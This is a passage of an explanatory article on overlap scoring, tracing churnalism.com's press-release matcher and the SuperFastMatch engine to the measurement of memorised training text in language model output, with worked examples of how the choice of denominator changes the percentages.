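# Scoring text overlap against a reference corpus, from churnalism.com to memorised text in language models

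## The press-release matcher and the question it raises about language models

Churnalism.com was a British website that compared press releases with news articles and reported how much text they shared. The Media Standards Trust, a charity that campaigned for better and more open news reporting, launched it on 23 February 2011. When a reader pasted in a press release, the site searched more than three million articles from the national newspapers, the BBC and Sky News for matching passages. Researchers now use the same kind of score on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to measure how much of a model's output repeats the text it was trained on.

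An overlap percentage that made sense for measuring copying in a newsroom may mean something else for a language model.

### Churnalism.com and Churnalism US

The BBC journalist Waseem Zakir apparently coined the word "churnalism", and the reporter Nick Davies popularised it in his 2008 book *Flat Earth News*. *Churnalism Exposed* (Moore, 2011) defines it as a news article that appears as journalism but "is essentially a press release without much added". Martin Moore directed the Trust, so the site worked from this definition.

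Davies drew on research at Cardiff University. For *The Quality and Independence of British Journalism*, Lewis, Williams and colleagues took domestic stories from the top end of the British press and searched for the public-relations material behind them. They verified such material in 41 per cent of the press stories. Another 13 per cent looked like the work of a press office, but the team could not confirm it. Together these make up the 54 per cent that the site and its press coverage repeated. Only 19 per cent of the stories came wholly or mainly from public relations, including a *Times* report on a George Cross that repeated a Ministry of Defence release almost word for word. The team cautioned that the other 46 per cent were not necessarily free of public relations just because no trace of it had been found. Any search for copying by comparison has this limit, because it cannot match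 a story to a release that was never collected.

According to iMediaEthics' *More on Churnalism*, the Trust had talked since 2006 about tracing articles to their sources, and the book and the Cardiff figures led it to start the project. Work began in spring 2010 and produced a prototype by the autumn. Moore illustrated what the finished site could show with a press release from Migration Watch UK, a group that lobbies against immigration, about the cost of appeals over family visits. The *Daily Express* article used 52 per cent of the release, the *Telegraph* slightly less, and the *Daily Mail* over a third.

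Newspapers were unlikely to publicise a site that embarrassed them. So the film director Chris Atkins, working with the Trust, fed them invented stories, including one about a "chastity garter" that would text a man when his partner was about to be unfaithful. The *Mail* ran it on the front page of its website. About 50,000 people visited churnalism.com in its first two weeks.

The Trust treated a high score as a reason for readers to look at an article and judge for themselves, not as proof of wrongdoing. Moore (2011), in *Churnalism.com Reveals Press Release Copy in News Stories*, quoted the site's guidance that "not all churnalism is bad": medical breakthroughs and school closures deserve coverage, and readers are still better off knowing which release an article came from. Moore told WNYC Studios that a reporter might understandably paste in a quotation or some figures, and began to doubt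 an article's originality only when the copying reached 60 or 70 per cent. Plagiarism Today's *Churnalism* notes that neither the British nor the American version of the site was a copyright detector.

The American version began because the Sunlight Foundation, a non-profit that worked for open government, wanted the software. Donovan Hide had written the matching program, SuperFastMatch, for the Trust, and a Sunlight grant paid for its release as open-source code, according to the Sunlight Foundation's *Announcing Superfastmatch*. The two organisations then built a second site together. Moore (2013), in *How to Detect Original Journalism vs. Churnalism from Press Releases*, thought the British site had always suffered because it depended on people taking the trouble to visit and paste in a release. Churnalism US, which opened on 23 April 2013, removed the need to paste in a release. Readers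 gave it a link or a block of text from an article, or installed a browser extension that checked articles in the background. According to the Sunlight Foundation's *Churnalism*, its database held most of Wikipedia, along with releases from news wires, the White House, congressional leaders and a sampling of large companies. One early match was an obituary of George Soros that Reuters had published by mistake while he was alive. It borrowed heavily from the quotations on his Wikipedia page.

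In February 2014 the Trust released a rebuilt British site. Nieman Lab (2014) reported that it now had a browser extension too, with code borrowed from the American one.

The British original, churnalism.com, took a press release and returned matching news articles. Drew Vogel, one of the developers of the American version, wrote in the Sunlight Foundation's *Churnalism US* (2013) that Sunlight's task was "the inverse of theirs". The two sites are sometimes confused. One account dates churnalism.com to April 2013 and says readers submit the address of an article, which describes the American tool. In 2011, iMediaEthics' *UK Site Churnalism Matches News Articles with Press Releases* also reversed the British site's process, telling readers to enter text from a news story.

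Every method of this kind compares a submitted text with a reference corpus, a collection of known texts. The direction of the comparison determines whether that corpus holds the possible copies or the possible originals. On churnalism.com in 2011, readers submitted an original and the site searched the three million articles for possible copies. Churnalism US did the reverse, checking a possible copy from the reader against a corpus of possible originals. Tests of language models work like Churnalism US, comparing a model's output with texts the model may have copied.

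### How a model comes to hold a text

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights. Software first cuts text into tokens, the units that the model reads and writes, which are often words or parts of words. "Dursley", for instance, may become "Durs" followed by "ley". In training, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text, and the training program then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that did. This is repeated over trillions of tokens. In an example from *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), a model trained on enough fairy tales gives "time" the highest probability after "once upon a".

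A language model generates text by repeating this prediction. The model gives a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The pick is usually partly random, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

This procedure does not distinguish general regularities of English from the exact wording of one page. Companies often argue in court that their models learn only patterns or statistical correlations. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that patterns in enough detail can describe anything perfectly, including a particular training text. A model that has learned such patterns has memorised the text, meaning that its weights encode the text and the model can reproduce it. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) gave Meta's model Llama 3.1 70B the words "Mr. and Mrs. Durs" and always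 selected the most likely next token. The model produced the text of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* word for word. They compare the model's probabilities at such a point to a loaded die that lands on three 95 times in a hundred. They also somewhat regret the term "memorisation", because it suggests a student preparing for an exam when it refers to a technical property of the weights.

That property is hard to see directly. Even the people who built a model generally cannot point to where it stores a passage, the way an engineer can point to the bits on a disk that make up a file. They have to study the model's output instead, and text matching gives them a way to tell whether that output is existing text.

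Regurgitation occurs when a model outputs memorised training text word for word, such as when someone asks for a bedtime story and gets a page of a published one. Extraction is deliberately prompting a model to reproduce training text, for example by pasting in the first paragraph of an article to get the rest. Cooper and Grimmelmann also apply both terms to near-exact copies.

The best-known extraction appears in the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, filed on 27 December 2023. The complaint showed ChatGPT continuing *Times* articles from their opening words. In one example, about New York's taxi trade, OpenAI's model GPT-4 reproduced paragraphs of the article with small changes, writing "its yellow cabs" for "its signature yellow cabs" and dropping some sentences about two mayors. OpenAI answered that the *Times* had misused the product and that ordinary users do not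 prompt it this way. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that one might as well sue a toothpick company, since anyone who measured a toothpick exactly enough could convert its length into the text of today's *Times*.

The joke's serious argument is that a sufficiently clever prompt can supply the answer. That does not explain the *Times*'s examples, where the prompts ran from a sentence to several paragraphs and did not contain the hundreds of words that followed. *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (2025) concludes that if the text was not in the prompt, and a match by luck is astronomically unlikely, the model memorised it in training. The argument still has some force where a prompt gives a lot away. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites work arguing that implicit cues in prompts can inflate estimates of memorisation. OpenAI's point about ordinary users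 also stands, but it concerns how often regurgitation happens, not whether the text is in the model.

### Why people measure it

Copyright gets most of the attention. Lemley and Cooper put the number of pending lawsuits over generative AI at more than a hundred. Most challenge the act of training, but a growing number concern output, and courts in two recent cases also considered whether the model itself contains a copy. A Munich court found in November 2025 that ChatGPT contained copyrighted song lyrics, while an English court found that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, did not contain a copy. American courts have yet to face the question. Lemley and Cooper expect the law to settle on a practical test, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. (Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these cases.) If they are right, measurements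 of overlap will matter a lot in court, and the numbers are already in dispute. *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo 2026) gives the contested rate as 0.00012 per cent. Such a figure can be accurate without resolving the dispute, because it depends on what counts as a match and whose prompts are included in the denominator.

Memorisation also raises a separate concern about privacy. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* notes that early attackers, with no access to a model's weights, extracted hundreds of word-for-word training sequences, some of them rare and sensitive. Later work focuses on personal information. A leaked phone number is a serious matter for its owner but barely changes the percentage of shared text, so a score built for press releases is a poor measure of this risk.

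Attribution is the motive closest to the Trust's. Someone who gets another writer's paragraph from a chatbot has the same interest in knowing its source as a newspaper reader. Researchers also care about originality, because a correct answer is weaker evidence of a model's ability if the model had memorised it. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the theory of language models, describes separating memorisation from generalisation (applying learned regularities to new material) as an ultimate goal of this research.

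### The terms of a comparison

A made-up example illustrates the terms used to describe overlap. A council's twelve-word press release reads, "The council will close the town library on Friday for urgent repairs." A submitted text of fifteen words reads, "Residents were angry to learn that the council will close the town library on Friday." The two share a run of nine words.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
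|---|---|---|
| n-gram | a run of n consecutive units (characters, words or tokens) from a text | "close the town" is a 3-gram of words |
| minimum match length | the shortest identical run that a method counts as shared text | with a minimum of five words the nine-word run counts; with a minimum of ten it does not |
| output share | the fraction of the submitted text or model output that lies inside matched passages | 9 of 15 words, or 60 per cent |
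| source share | the fraction of one known source that reappears in the submitted text or model output | 9 of 12 words, or 75 per cent |
| near-verbatim | identical except for small insertions, deletions or substitutions | "The council will shut the town library on Friday for urgent repairs." |
| paraphrase | the same content in different words, with few or no long runs in common with the source | "Borrowers will find the doors locked at the end of the week while builders mend the branch." |

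An overlap score between a press release and a newspaper article is fairly easy to interpret. The release existed first and the reporter had a copy, so a long shared passage almost certainly means that somebody pasted it. Rijo explains that a language model rebuilds a passage from its weights, token by token, rather than retrieving it from a database when a request arrives. A shared passage in the model's output therefore has to serve as evidence about training that took place months or years earlier.

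The method works on text from a language model only if four conditions hold. A shared run of words must still be a sign of copying, rather than a phrase that any fluent writer would produce. The percentage must still rise and fall with the amount of copied text, including text the model has altered. The reference corpus must contain what the model could have copied, or a score of zero is uninformative. The threshold, which churnalism.com set at 20 per cent, must still separate suspicious texts from innocent ones. Each condition can fail independently of the others, and the software will output a percentage even if one does.

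## How the matcher finds shared passages

SuperFastMatch, Donovan Hide's matching engine, has to find the runs of characters that a submitted text shares with any of several million documents while a reader waits. It turns short pieces of text into numbers and looks the numbers up. The length of those pieces is the setting that mostly determines which passages it finds. The procedure doesn't depend on who or what wrote the text, so it would run unchanged on a chatbot's answer.

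### Shared words and diffs

The Trust first looked for distinctive words that appeared in both a press release and an article. According to Moore, this helped to find articles on a similar subject but was "highly erratic in pinpointing churn". Two reporters who cover the same trial independently will both use the defendant's name, the name of the court and the length of the sentence. A reporter who pastes in three bland paragraphs from a release may share no more unusual words with it than one who wrote the whole article independently. Evidence of pasting therefore has to come from the same words appearing in the same order.

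A diff program takes order into account, but too strictly to match text that has been moved. It compares two versions of a file by finding the longest sequence of lines or characters that occurs in the same order in both, and reports everything else as an addition or a deletion. Suppose a press release has paragraphs A, B and C, and a reporter moves C to the top. A diff can match A and B, or C, but not all three, because C comes last in one text and first in the other. The Sunlight Foundation judged diff unsuitable for most types of documents. Literary scholars had the same trouble with Juxta, a program for comparing versions of a text. Fox (2012), in *positions off*, told Hide that Juxta could not handle passages that lay far apart, and that a team at the University of Virginia was adding SuperFastMatch to it for that reason. A diff also compares only two texts at a time, so a single query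 to churnalism.com would have taken three million runs.

### From text to numbers

Hide explained the engine's steps in September 2011, replying to Tauberer (2011) in the mailing-list thread *How does it work?*. Josh Tauberer ran GovTrack, a site that follows legislation in the US Congress, and wanted to detect when one bill had incorporated the text of another.

The engine first normalises the text, removing differences that should not count. It converts capitals to lower case, so that "Library" in a headline matches "library" in a sentence. Spacing and punctuation took more work. When Fox loaded two editions of a book with almost identical prefaces, the engine kept cutting the matches short. One stopped after "I need not dilate here on the characteristics of" because the two editions broke their lines in different places. In ASCII, the standard numbering of basic characters, line breaks,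 spaces, commas, full stops, hyphens and straight quotation marks all have numbers below 47. Hide changed the engine to treat all of them as character 47, so that a line break matched a space.

This swaps characters one for one and deletes none. Hide told Fox that deleting characters would have made it hard to calculate where a match sat in the original document. An extra character therefore still breaks a match. One edition hyphenated words that the other left whole, and Hide was not sure the engine could easily deal with that. Extra spaces at the start of a line caused the same problem, and Hide advised stripping them out before loading the text. If the rule did nothing else, a curly apostrophe would also have failed to match a straight one, because only the straight one has a character code below 47.

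The engine then cuts the normalised text into overlapping windows of a fixed number of characters (character n-grams), each starting one character after the previous one. A text of L characters therefore contains L − w + 1 windows of w characters. The first British version used windows of 15 characters, or about two or three words. In the council press release example, the nine shared words "the council will close the town library on Friday" total 49 characters, so they contain 35 such windows.

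A hash function converts each window into a number, and always gives the same number for the same text. SuperFastMatch uses a rolling hash, which calculates each number from the one before, so the program doesn't have to read the whole window again. In the string 31415, for example, the first window of three digits is 314. A rolling hash gets the next window, 141, by subtracting 300, multiplying what is left by ten and adding the incoming 1. For text, it does the same with character codes in place of digits, then cuts the result down to a fixed size.

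### 67 million numbers for billions of windows

Churnalism US used 26-bit hashes, according to the Sunlight Foundation. A 26-bit hash can take 2^26, or 67,108,864, different values. A window of fifteen characters drawn only from the 26 letters and a space can contain any of 27^15 strings, about 3 × 10^21, so on average about 44 trillion possible strings share each hash value.

Almost all of those strings are gibberish that nobody will ever write, but the real text also contained more distinct windows than the 67 million hash values could cover. A new window starts at nearly every character, so a corpus of about eleven million words already has as many windows as there are hash values. The American corpus, which included most of Wikipedia, had billions of characters. Many windows repeat, but not nearly enough to reduce the number of distinct windows to 67 million. Different windows must therefore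 sometimes receive the same hash value, which programmers call a collision.

Other hash functions avoid this by using longer numbers. MD5, which the Sunlight Foundation's developers offered as a comparison, produces 128 bits, enough to make the chance of an accidental collision negligible. SuperFastMatch accepts collisions in exchange for a smaller index. It treats two windows with the same hash as a probable match, then compares their text and discards the false matches. Comparing text is slow, but hashing leaves far fewer windows to check. Hashing also never misses a real match, because identical windows always have the same hash.

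Two unrelated texts can produce false matches when different windows hash to the same value. If each text is 3,000 characters long, it has 2,986 windows of 15 characters, which makes about 8.9 million pairs of windows. If the hash function spreads its values evenly, each pair has a one in 67 million chance of colliding. Leaving aside any phrases the texts really share, the expected number of collisions is therefore 0.13, or one for every seven or eight pairs of texts. A single pasted sentence of 100 characters produces 86 matching windows in a row, so real copying is easy to spot when comparing against one document. Against three million documents of that length, the same rate gives about 400,000 false matches, so the engine has to reduce the number of candidate documents before it compares any text exactly.

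The hash width, in bits, is adjustable. Lee (2011), in *some notes on using SFM on an EC2 high-memory instance*, described the program crashing on a rented machine with 15.7 GB of memory after loading about 130 files that totalled 2.7 GB. Hide suspected a bug in one of the status pages, but also said that hash width affects memory use most. The default was 28 bits, and 24 would save memory but slow the search. In the example above, 28 bits would lower the expected collisions to 0.03 per comparison and 24 would raise them to about 0.5. The installation notes for the Media Standards Trust's *superfastmatch* suggest 24 bits for a machine with less than 8 GB of memory and fewer than four processor cores.

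### The index

The engine stores the hashes in an inverted index. Instead of listing the hashes in each document, it lists the documents for each hash, much as the index of a book lists pages for each subject. Hide illustrated this for Tauberer with three tiny documents, "the theory", "the theorising" and "the theorizing", using windows of three characters and invented hash values. Part of the resulting index looks like this:

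| Window | Invented hash | Documents that contain it |
|---|---|---|
| "the" | 099 | "the theory", "the theorising", "the theorizing" |
| "ori" | 020 | "the theorising", "the theorizing" |
| "ing" | 004 | "the theorising", "the theorizing" |
| "ory" | 198 | "the theory" |
| "riz" | 432 | "the theorizing" |

To find the document most similar to "the theorizing", the engine looks up each of that phrase's hashes and counts how often each other document appears. "The theorising" shares eight hashes with it and "the theory" shares six. The window "the" occurs twice in all three strings, but the index counts it once.

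A real index of this kind is large, since it needs an entry for almost every character of the corpus. The American version compressed it in two ways. Because the index keeps the hashes in sorted order, it can store each one as its difference from the previous hash. For example, 40,000,012, 40,000,019 and 40,000,050 become 40,000,012, 7 and 31. The first number needs 26 bits, but 7 needs only three bits and 31 only five. A variable-length encoding stores the smaller numbers in fewer bits, with a little extra to mark where each number ends.

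The second saving came from storing the result in a sparsetable, an array that uses very little memory for its empty places. Each one takes one to two bits, according to *Implementation of sparse_hash_map, dense_hash_map, and sparsetable*. At that rate, 67 million empty places would take up at most 17 MB, against more than 500 MB in an ordinary table that reserved eight bytes for each. Even with both savings, the American index had reached about 20 GB when the site opened, and it was still growing. The index was held in memory, so a reboot erased it, and the developers provided tools to back it up and restore it.

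The original British server needed much more expensive hardware than the C++ rewrite that Hide (2011) describes in *SuperFastMatch status*. The old server had 64 GB of memory and kept 48 GB in use. For an 8 GB corpus, the new version needed 8 GB for the lists of document numbers and another 2 GB of overhead. The whole index was in memory, so searches never had to wait for a disk. The Sunlight Foundation's demonstration loaded the Bible, the Koran and ten classic novels and found every overlap between them in about 45 seconds on a three-year-old laptop.

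Hide also noted that more collisions improve the compression. A narrower hash maps the same windows to a smaller range of numbers, so the differences between neighbouring numbers shrink. It also produces more false matches, and the best balance depends on the size and nature of the corpus. His figures work out at about one byte of document numbers per character of text. At that rate, an index for the trillions of tokens in a modern training corpus would need several terabytes of memory.

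### From matching windows to passages

The engine uses the index to rank documents by how many hashes they share with the submitted text, and keeps the top ten or twenty. When narrow hashes cause many collisions, it can count a match only if it falls close enough to the previous match in the same document. This removes most of the collisions, because they are scattered at random, while matches from copied text are clustered.

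The cut-off is a weak point because it can discard a genuine match before the engine compares any text. This matters little for a news story based on one press release, since the release will normally rank at or near the top. But a chatbot's answer could in principle contain one sentence from each of thirty web pages, and a limit of twenty would then miss at least ten of the sources.

The engine next compares the submitted text with each remaining candidate. It collects the candidate's hashes into a set and builds a Bloom filter as it does so. A Bloom filter is a row of bits that all start at zero, and each hash in the candidate sets a few particular bits to one. To test a hash from the submitted text, the program checks the bits that hash would set. If any of them is still zero, the hash is definitely absent from the candidate. If they are all ones, the hash is probably present, but other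 hashes may have set those bits, so the program looks it up in the full set. Most windows in a typical article match nothing, and checking a few bits is a quick way to rule them out.

The engine records where each surviving hash occurs in both texts, filters out the bad matches, and joins neighbouring matches into passages. Hide described this last step as two cursors, one in each text, that start at a matching window and move forward together for as long as the next windows also match. When the match ends, the engine records the passage and looks for the next one. A chain of k consecutive windows, each of w characters, makes a passage of k + w − 1 characters, so the 35 windows in the council example form the original 49 characters. The cursors can start anywhere in either text, so the engine finds a paragraph that a reporter has moved from the bottom to the top as easily as one left in place.

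The engine then strips surrounding spaces from each passage and drops any that are now shorter than the window. With a window of 15 characters, for example, it drops "the town hall", which has 15 characters with a space at each end but only 13 without them. Another setting ends a match when half of a window is characters other than letters and digits, which keeps out rows of asterisks between chapters. Finally, the engine sorts the passages by length.

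The window size is therefore the minimum match length.

### "Theorising" and "theorizing"

Hide finished the explanation to Tauberer by comparing "the theorising" with "the theorizing". Each has 14 characters, counting the space, and they differ in one. With windows of three characters, the engine finds "the theori", which starts at position 0 in both (counting from zero), and "ing". Hide's post gives the position of "ing" as 12, but it starts at 11, right after the "s" or "z". Together the two passages cover 13 of the 14 characters.

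| Window size | Passages found | Characters covered | Share of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | "the theori" and "ing" | 13 of 14 | 93 per cent |
| 4 | "the theori" | 10 of 14 | 71 per cent |
| 15 | none | 0 of 14 | 0 per cent |

The texts are the same in every row. With a window of four, "ing" is too short to count. A window of 15 is longer than either string, and any window above ten would find nothing because the longest shared run has ten characters. Such a short example exaggerates the effect. In a long passage with at least 15 identical characters on each side of the changed letter, the engine would find both sides and leave out only that letter.

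Hide's output also lists a third match, between the "the" at the start of one string and the "the" inside "theorizing" in the other. The lengths of the three matches add up to 16 characters, which is 114 per cent of a 14-character text. A sensible percentage has to count each character of the text once, however many matches it belongs to. Matches overlap in real output too. A sample that Hide posted for Fox includes a match of 26 characters starting at position 410 and another of 39 characters starting at position 423, so 13 characters appear in both.

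A longer window removes many trivial matches, and the installation notes use 30 characters for their demonstration on classic novels. A 30-character minimum would still return some matches that aren't copying. Hide told Fox that searching long books against themselves turned up "The gentleman in the white waistcoat" in *Oliver Twist*. That phrase, which Dickens repeats to describe one of his characters, is 36 characters long and would pass the minimum.

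## How shared passages become a percentage

The amount of text that two documents share is the total length of the passages SuperFastMatch finds, with no character counted twice. Dividing that total by the length of either document gives a percentage.

Suppose a reporter copies 1,200 characters from a press release of 2,000 characters into a news article of 6,000. The overlap can correctly be reported as 60 per cent of the release or 20 per cent of the article.

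### Output share and source share

Let x be the possible copy, such as a news article or a chatbot's answer. Let D be a collection of possible originals and d any one of them, and let n be the minimum match length. A position in x (one character, word or token) counts as matched if it lies inside a run of at least n units that also appears in D. Write M(x, D) for the number of matched positions and |x| for the length of x. Then:

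output share = M(x, D) / |x|

Source share applies the same count to a single original. It takes the positions in d that lie inside a run of at least n units also found in x, and divides by the length of d:

source share = M(d, x) / |d|

It makes no difference which text the reader submits, so both formulas apply equally to churnalism.com and Churnalism US.

If neither text repeats a shared passage, the two counts are equal and the scores differ only by the ratio of the lengths. The article above is three times as long as the release, so its output share is a third of the source share. The counts can differ when either text repeats a passage. If a newspaper prints a 100-character quotation from the release under the headline and again in the body of the story, the article has 200 matched characters and the release has 100.

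Computer scientists drew this distinction well before 2011. In *On the resemblance and containment of documents*, Broder defined the containment of document A in document B as the number of n-grams they share divided by the number in A. Swapping A and B changes the denominator and therefore the result. Broder's other measure, resemblance, divides by the number of different n-grams in the two documents combined, which gives a single figure for the pair. Resemblance suited sorting 30 million web pages into groups of near-duplicates, but it is a poor measure of copying. If a newspaper pastes a whole 2,000-character release into a 20,000-character feature, the resemblance is only about 10 per cent.

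Counting n-grams also gives different percentages from counting positions. In the council library example, counting words gave an output share of 60 per cent and a source share of 75. With five-word n-grams, the shared nine-word run contains five of the article's eleven n-grams and five of the release's eight, so the containments are 45 and 63 per cent. Two programs can therefore report very different percentages for the same two texts, even with the same minimum match length.

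### What churnalism.com displayed

According to Journalism.co.uk's *New site aims to expose practice of 'churnalism'*, the site showed users how much the newspaper had cut, how much it had pasted, and how many characters overlapped. The article does not define "cut" or "pasted". "Cut" was probably the share of the release that the reporter took, and "pasted" was probably the share of the newspaper article that this text filled. If so, the site showed source share and output share side by side.

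Other evidence is less consistent with this reading. In its launch announcement, the Trust promised only one percentage, that of "a press release cut and pasted into news articles". (The text survives in a blog post by the agency Prohibition PR.) In November 2011 an anonymous writer on the blog *i-squared* ran 386 releases from Defra, the British environment ministry, through the site. One of them listed public bodies that the government intended to abolish, along with several paragraphs of context. Two articles copied the list and left out the context. The blogger remarked that if the release had contained only the list, both would have scored "close to 100% pastes". Removing unused text from a release raises the source share but doesn't change the output share. So either "pasted" was a share of the release after all, or the blogger was using the word loosely.

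When explaining how the site worked, Moore consistently described the score as a percentage of the release. The Australian journalist Graham Readfearn did the same on the news site Crikey. The *Guardian*, quoted in Reason's *Churning and Churning in the Media Gyre*, described a "churn rating" as a percentage of the article. Online Journalism Blog's *Signals of churnalism?* (2011) uses both measures. It opens with the share of a release that newspapers reproduced, and later proposes using the site to find what proportion of an article is identical to a release.

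The figures in circulation therefore have different denominators:

| Figure | What it describes | Share of | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 per cent | the *Express* on the cost of immigration appeals | the release | Moore |
| 97 per cent | the *Telegraph* on a "thunder-thighs" dinosaur | the article | iMediaEthics |
| 98 per cent | the *Mail* on a survey about women's spending | unclear | Reason |
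| 50 to 60 per cent | what Moore said an article could contain | the article | IJNet |

The *Telegraph*'s 97 per cent and the *Express*'s 52 are not directly comparable, because a single article could receive both scores. If a reporter copies 1,040 characters from a 2,000-character release into an article of 1,072 characters, the source share (how much of the release was copied) is 52 per cent and the output share (how much of the article is copied text) is 97 per cent.

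### The 20 per cent rule

The site's FAQ, as quoted in Linux Today's *Moving beyond the Microsoft monoculture*, set the threshold for possible churn at a "similarity" greater than 20 per cent but did not specify the denominator. The choice of denominator matters in the opening example, where the source share of 60 per cent exceeds the threshold but the output share of exactly 20 per cent does not.

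If the rule used source share, as Moore's account implies, a 2,000-character release needed 401 matching characters, or about 65 words. The rule would then flag a 20,000-character feature that quoted two long official statements of that total length from the release, although they made up only 2 per cent of the feature. It would miss a 1,500-character article copied entirely from a 10,000-character release, because the article contained only 15 per cent of the release. Output share reverses both results, but it would flag a 500-character news brief for a single matching sentence of 101 characters.

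Output share is the better score for a reader who wants to know whether an article is essentially a press release. Source share suits a press officer who wants to know how much of a release got into the papers. Source share also depends on padding that no reporter would use, such as contact details and background notes. The *i-squared* blogger left this padding in the Defra releases and warned that it favoured the newspapers. Even so, the run found 1,959 detectable matches, of which the blogger classed 173 as significant and 18 as major.

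Some users may have changed the denominator without realising it. In a comment on the Online Journalism Blog post, Hide observed that people with a strong hunch about an article seemed to paste in the article itself. The score would then be the percentage of that article that matched other newspapers' stories, or 100 per cent if the site had already indexed the article, because it would match itself. Hide thought such searches could still be useful, since passages common to several papers' versions of a story very likely came from the release behind them, and a reader could put those passages into a search engine to find it.

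The number of overlapping characters needs no denominator, which also makes it easy to misread. In *Internet kills the PR star*, Bloom found counts of 1,046 for the *Herald*, 1,027 for the BBC and 475 for the *Express* for a release about the supermarket Waitrose opening its first Glasgow store. Bloom wondered whether the BBC was embarrassed to have copied more than a notorious tabloid. Because all three counts refer to the same release, they rank the articles by source share, but they don't measure how much of each article was original. If the *Express* item had 600 characters and the BBC's had 3,000 (both lengths are invented), text from the release would make up 79 per cent of the first and 34 per cent of the second.

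The denominator matters much less when a newspaper prints a release whole. Readfearn compared a 251-word release from the Queensland Gas Company with a story in the *Gladstone Observer*, which had added a 13-word introduction and changed nothing else. The source share is 100 per cent and the output share is 95 per cent. Churn of this kind was the Trust's main target, so the loose descriptions of the score probably did little harm.

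### Sunlight's "density"

The developers of Churnalism US also changed what counted as shared text by removing fragments that consisted mostly of long proper nouns. The Sunlight Foundation's example was "the President of the United States of America", which has 45 characters, three times the 15-character minimum of the first British version, and may appear in any two stories about the White House. GXpress' *Detecting content churn* (2013) mentions another uninteresting match, the standard paragraph about a company that press officers attach to the end of every release.

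The developers wanted to remove quotations too, but web pages mark them so inconsistently that the software could not find them reliably. They came to see keeping the quotations as an advantage, because the matches showed which parts of a speech a newspaper had quoted.

Churnalism US ranked what was left by the total number of overlapping characters and the "density" of the overlap. The Sunlight Foundation's post gives no formula for density, but says it depends on how close together the shared passages lie, relative to the lengths of both documents. A 3,000-word article that shares two sentences with a release is less interesting than a 1,000-word article that shares two paragraphs. Length alone could produce that ranking, but the post adds that two articles of the same length can share the same two sentences with a release and still churn it to different degrees.

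A percentage cannot capture that second difference. Take two 6,000-character articles that each share 1,200 characters with the same 2,000-character release. In one, the shared text is a run of passages near the top with a word or two changed between them. In the other, it is 24 fragments of 50 characters scattered throughout, many of them job titles and committee names. Both articles have an output share of 20 per cent and a source share of 60 per cent. The first looks as if a reporter pasted in several paragraphs and then tidied them up, the pattern the developers meant density to pick out. But the score sorted results for a human reader, and a density figure means little to someone who does not know how the program calculated it. Applying it to chatbots would mean working from Sunlight's published code or devising a new measure.

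### An answer and a book

Press releases and news articles are usually roughly similar in length, but a chatbot's answer is much shorter than many of the texts it might repeat. If 380 words of a 400-word answer come from an 80,000-word book, the output share is 95 per cent and the source share is 0.475 per cent. Both figures are accurate, so a lawyer for the author could quote the first and a lawyer for the AI company the second.

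The output share is the right score for judging whether the answer is original, and this one is almost entirely copied. The source share is better for judging how much of the book the model has reproduced, but a 400-word answer could not contain more than half a per cent of the book, even if every word were copied. An author who wanted to measure the total would have to collect many answers, mark every position in the book that appeared in at least one of them, and divide the number of marked positions by the length of the book. If each answer copied 380 new words, covering the whole book would take 211 answers.

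This pooled score measures how much of the source is reproduced, regardless of how many people read it. If a thousand people receive the same 380 words, the source share is still 0.475 per cent. An author worried about lost sales may care more about the number of readers than about the fraction of the book reproduced.

Source share also depends on what counts as one source. Suppose the 80,000-word book is an anthology, and the 380 words come from a 400-word poem. The model has then reproduced 95 per cent of the poem and 0.475 per cent of the anthology. The poet and the anthology's publisher would reasonably choose different denominators. Song lyrics, the subject of the Munich case, raise the same problem, since many are short enough to fit in one answer.

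### What an average hides

A researcher who tests a model has to combine thousands of scores. For example, two tests might each collect a thousand answers of 1,000 characters. In the first, ten answers are copied from end to end and the rest contain no matches. In the second, 200 answers each contain one matching phrase of 50 characters. The average output share is 1 per cent in both tests, even though the second model repeated only short phrases, some of which may be idioms or book titles.

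The method of averaging also affects the percentage. Suppose a model gives one answer of 100 characters, all copied, and another of 9,900 characters, none copied. The mean of the two answers' copied shares is 50 per cent, but dividing the total copied characters by the total characters gives 1 per cent. The first method weights both answers equally, while the second gives the longer answer more weight. A published rate is hard to interpret unless the researchers state which method they used.

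The average source share is even less informative for an individual author. If a model reproduces one book in full and nothing from 9,999 others, the mean source share across the 10,000 books is 0.01 per cent. A table of the highest scores would show the fully reproduced book. For a single answer, the length of the longest match would similarly reveal a long copied passage, and SuperFastMatch already sorts its passages by length.

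Churnalism.com used a cruder summary when it began listing suspected churn by news outlet. Readfearn found 495 suspect articles from the *Guardian*'s website over three years and more than 700 from the *Mail*'s. Without the total number of articles each site published, these counts cannot show which paper relied more on press releases.

### One source or the whole corpus

Churnalism.com compared a text with one article at a time and gave each article its own score. A chatbot's answer can copy different passages from several sources, and each pairwise score then understates the total copied because it counts only the overlap with one source.

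Suppose a 1,000-character answer copies a different 200-character passage from each of three web pages. Its output share is 20 per cent against any one page, but 60 per cent against a corpus containing all three, because the formula counts a position as matched if the run appears in any document. A pairwise test, which compares the answer with one page at a time, would not flag it if the threshold were anything above 20 per cent.

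The whole-corpus score is never lower than the highest pairwise score and never higher than the sum of all the pairwise scores. It equals the sum only when no two documents match the same part of the answer. When documents repeat one another, the sum counts the same text more than once and can exceed 100 per cent. If fifty websites carry the same 200-character passage, a 1,000-character answer that includes it scores 20 per cent against each. Those scores add up to 1,000 per cent, but the whole-corpus score is 20 per cent.

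Judging the originality of an answer therefore requires the whole-corpus output share. Pairwise scores are needed to trace copied text because they show which document each passage matched. Even a perfect pairwise score does not show which document the copyist used. Jo Badge, who worked on student plagiarism, explained why in a comment on the Online Journalism Blog post. When the plagiarism checker Turnitin highlighted a news article in a student's essay, Badge could never be sure that the student had used that article, because so many others recycled the same release. Such duplicates are common on the web. Of the roughly 30 million pages in Broder's test, 5.3 million were in groups of identical pages.

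Adding documents to the corpus can raise the whole-corpus score but never lower it. If a fourth web page contains another 150 characters of the answer above, adding that page raises the answer's score from 60 per cent to 75.

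## What the reference corpus contains, and how one of training size is searched

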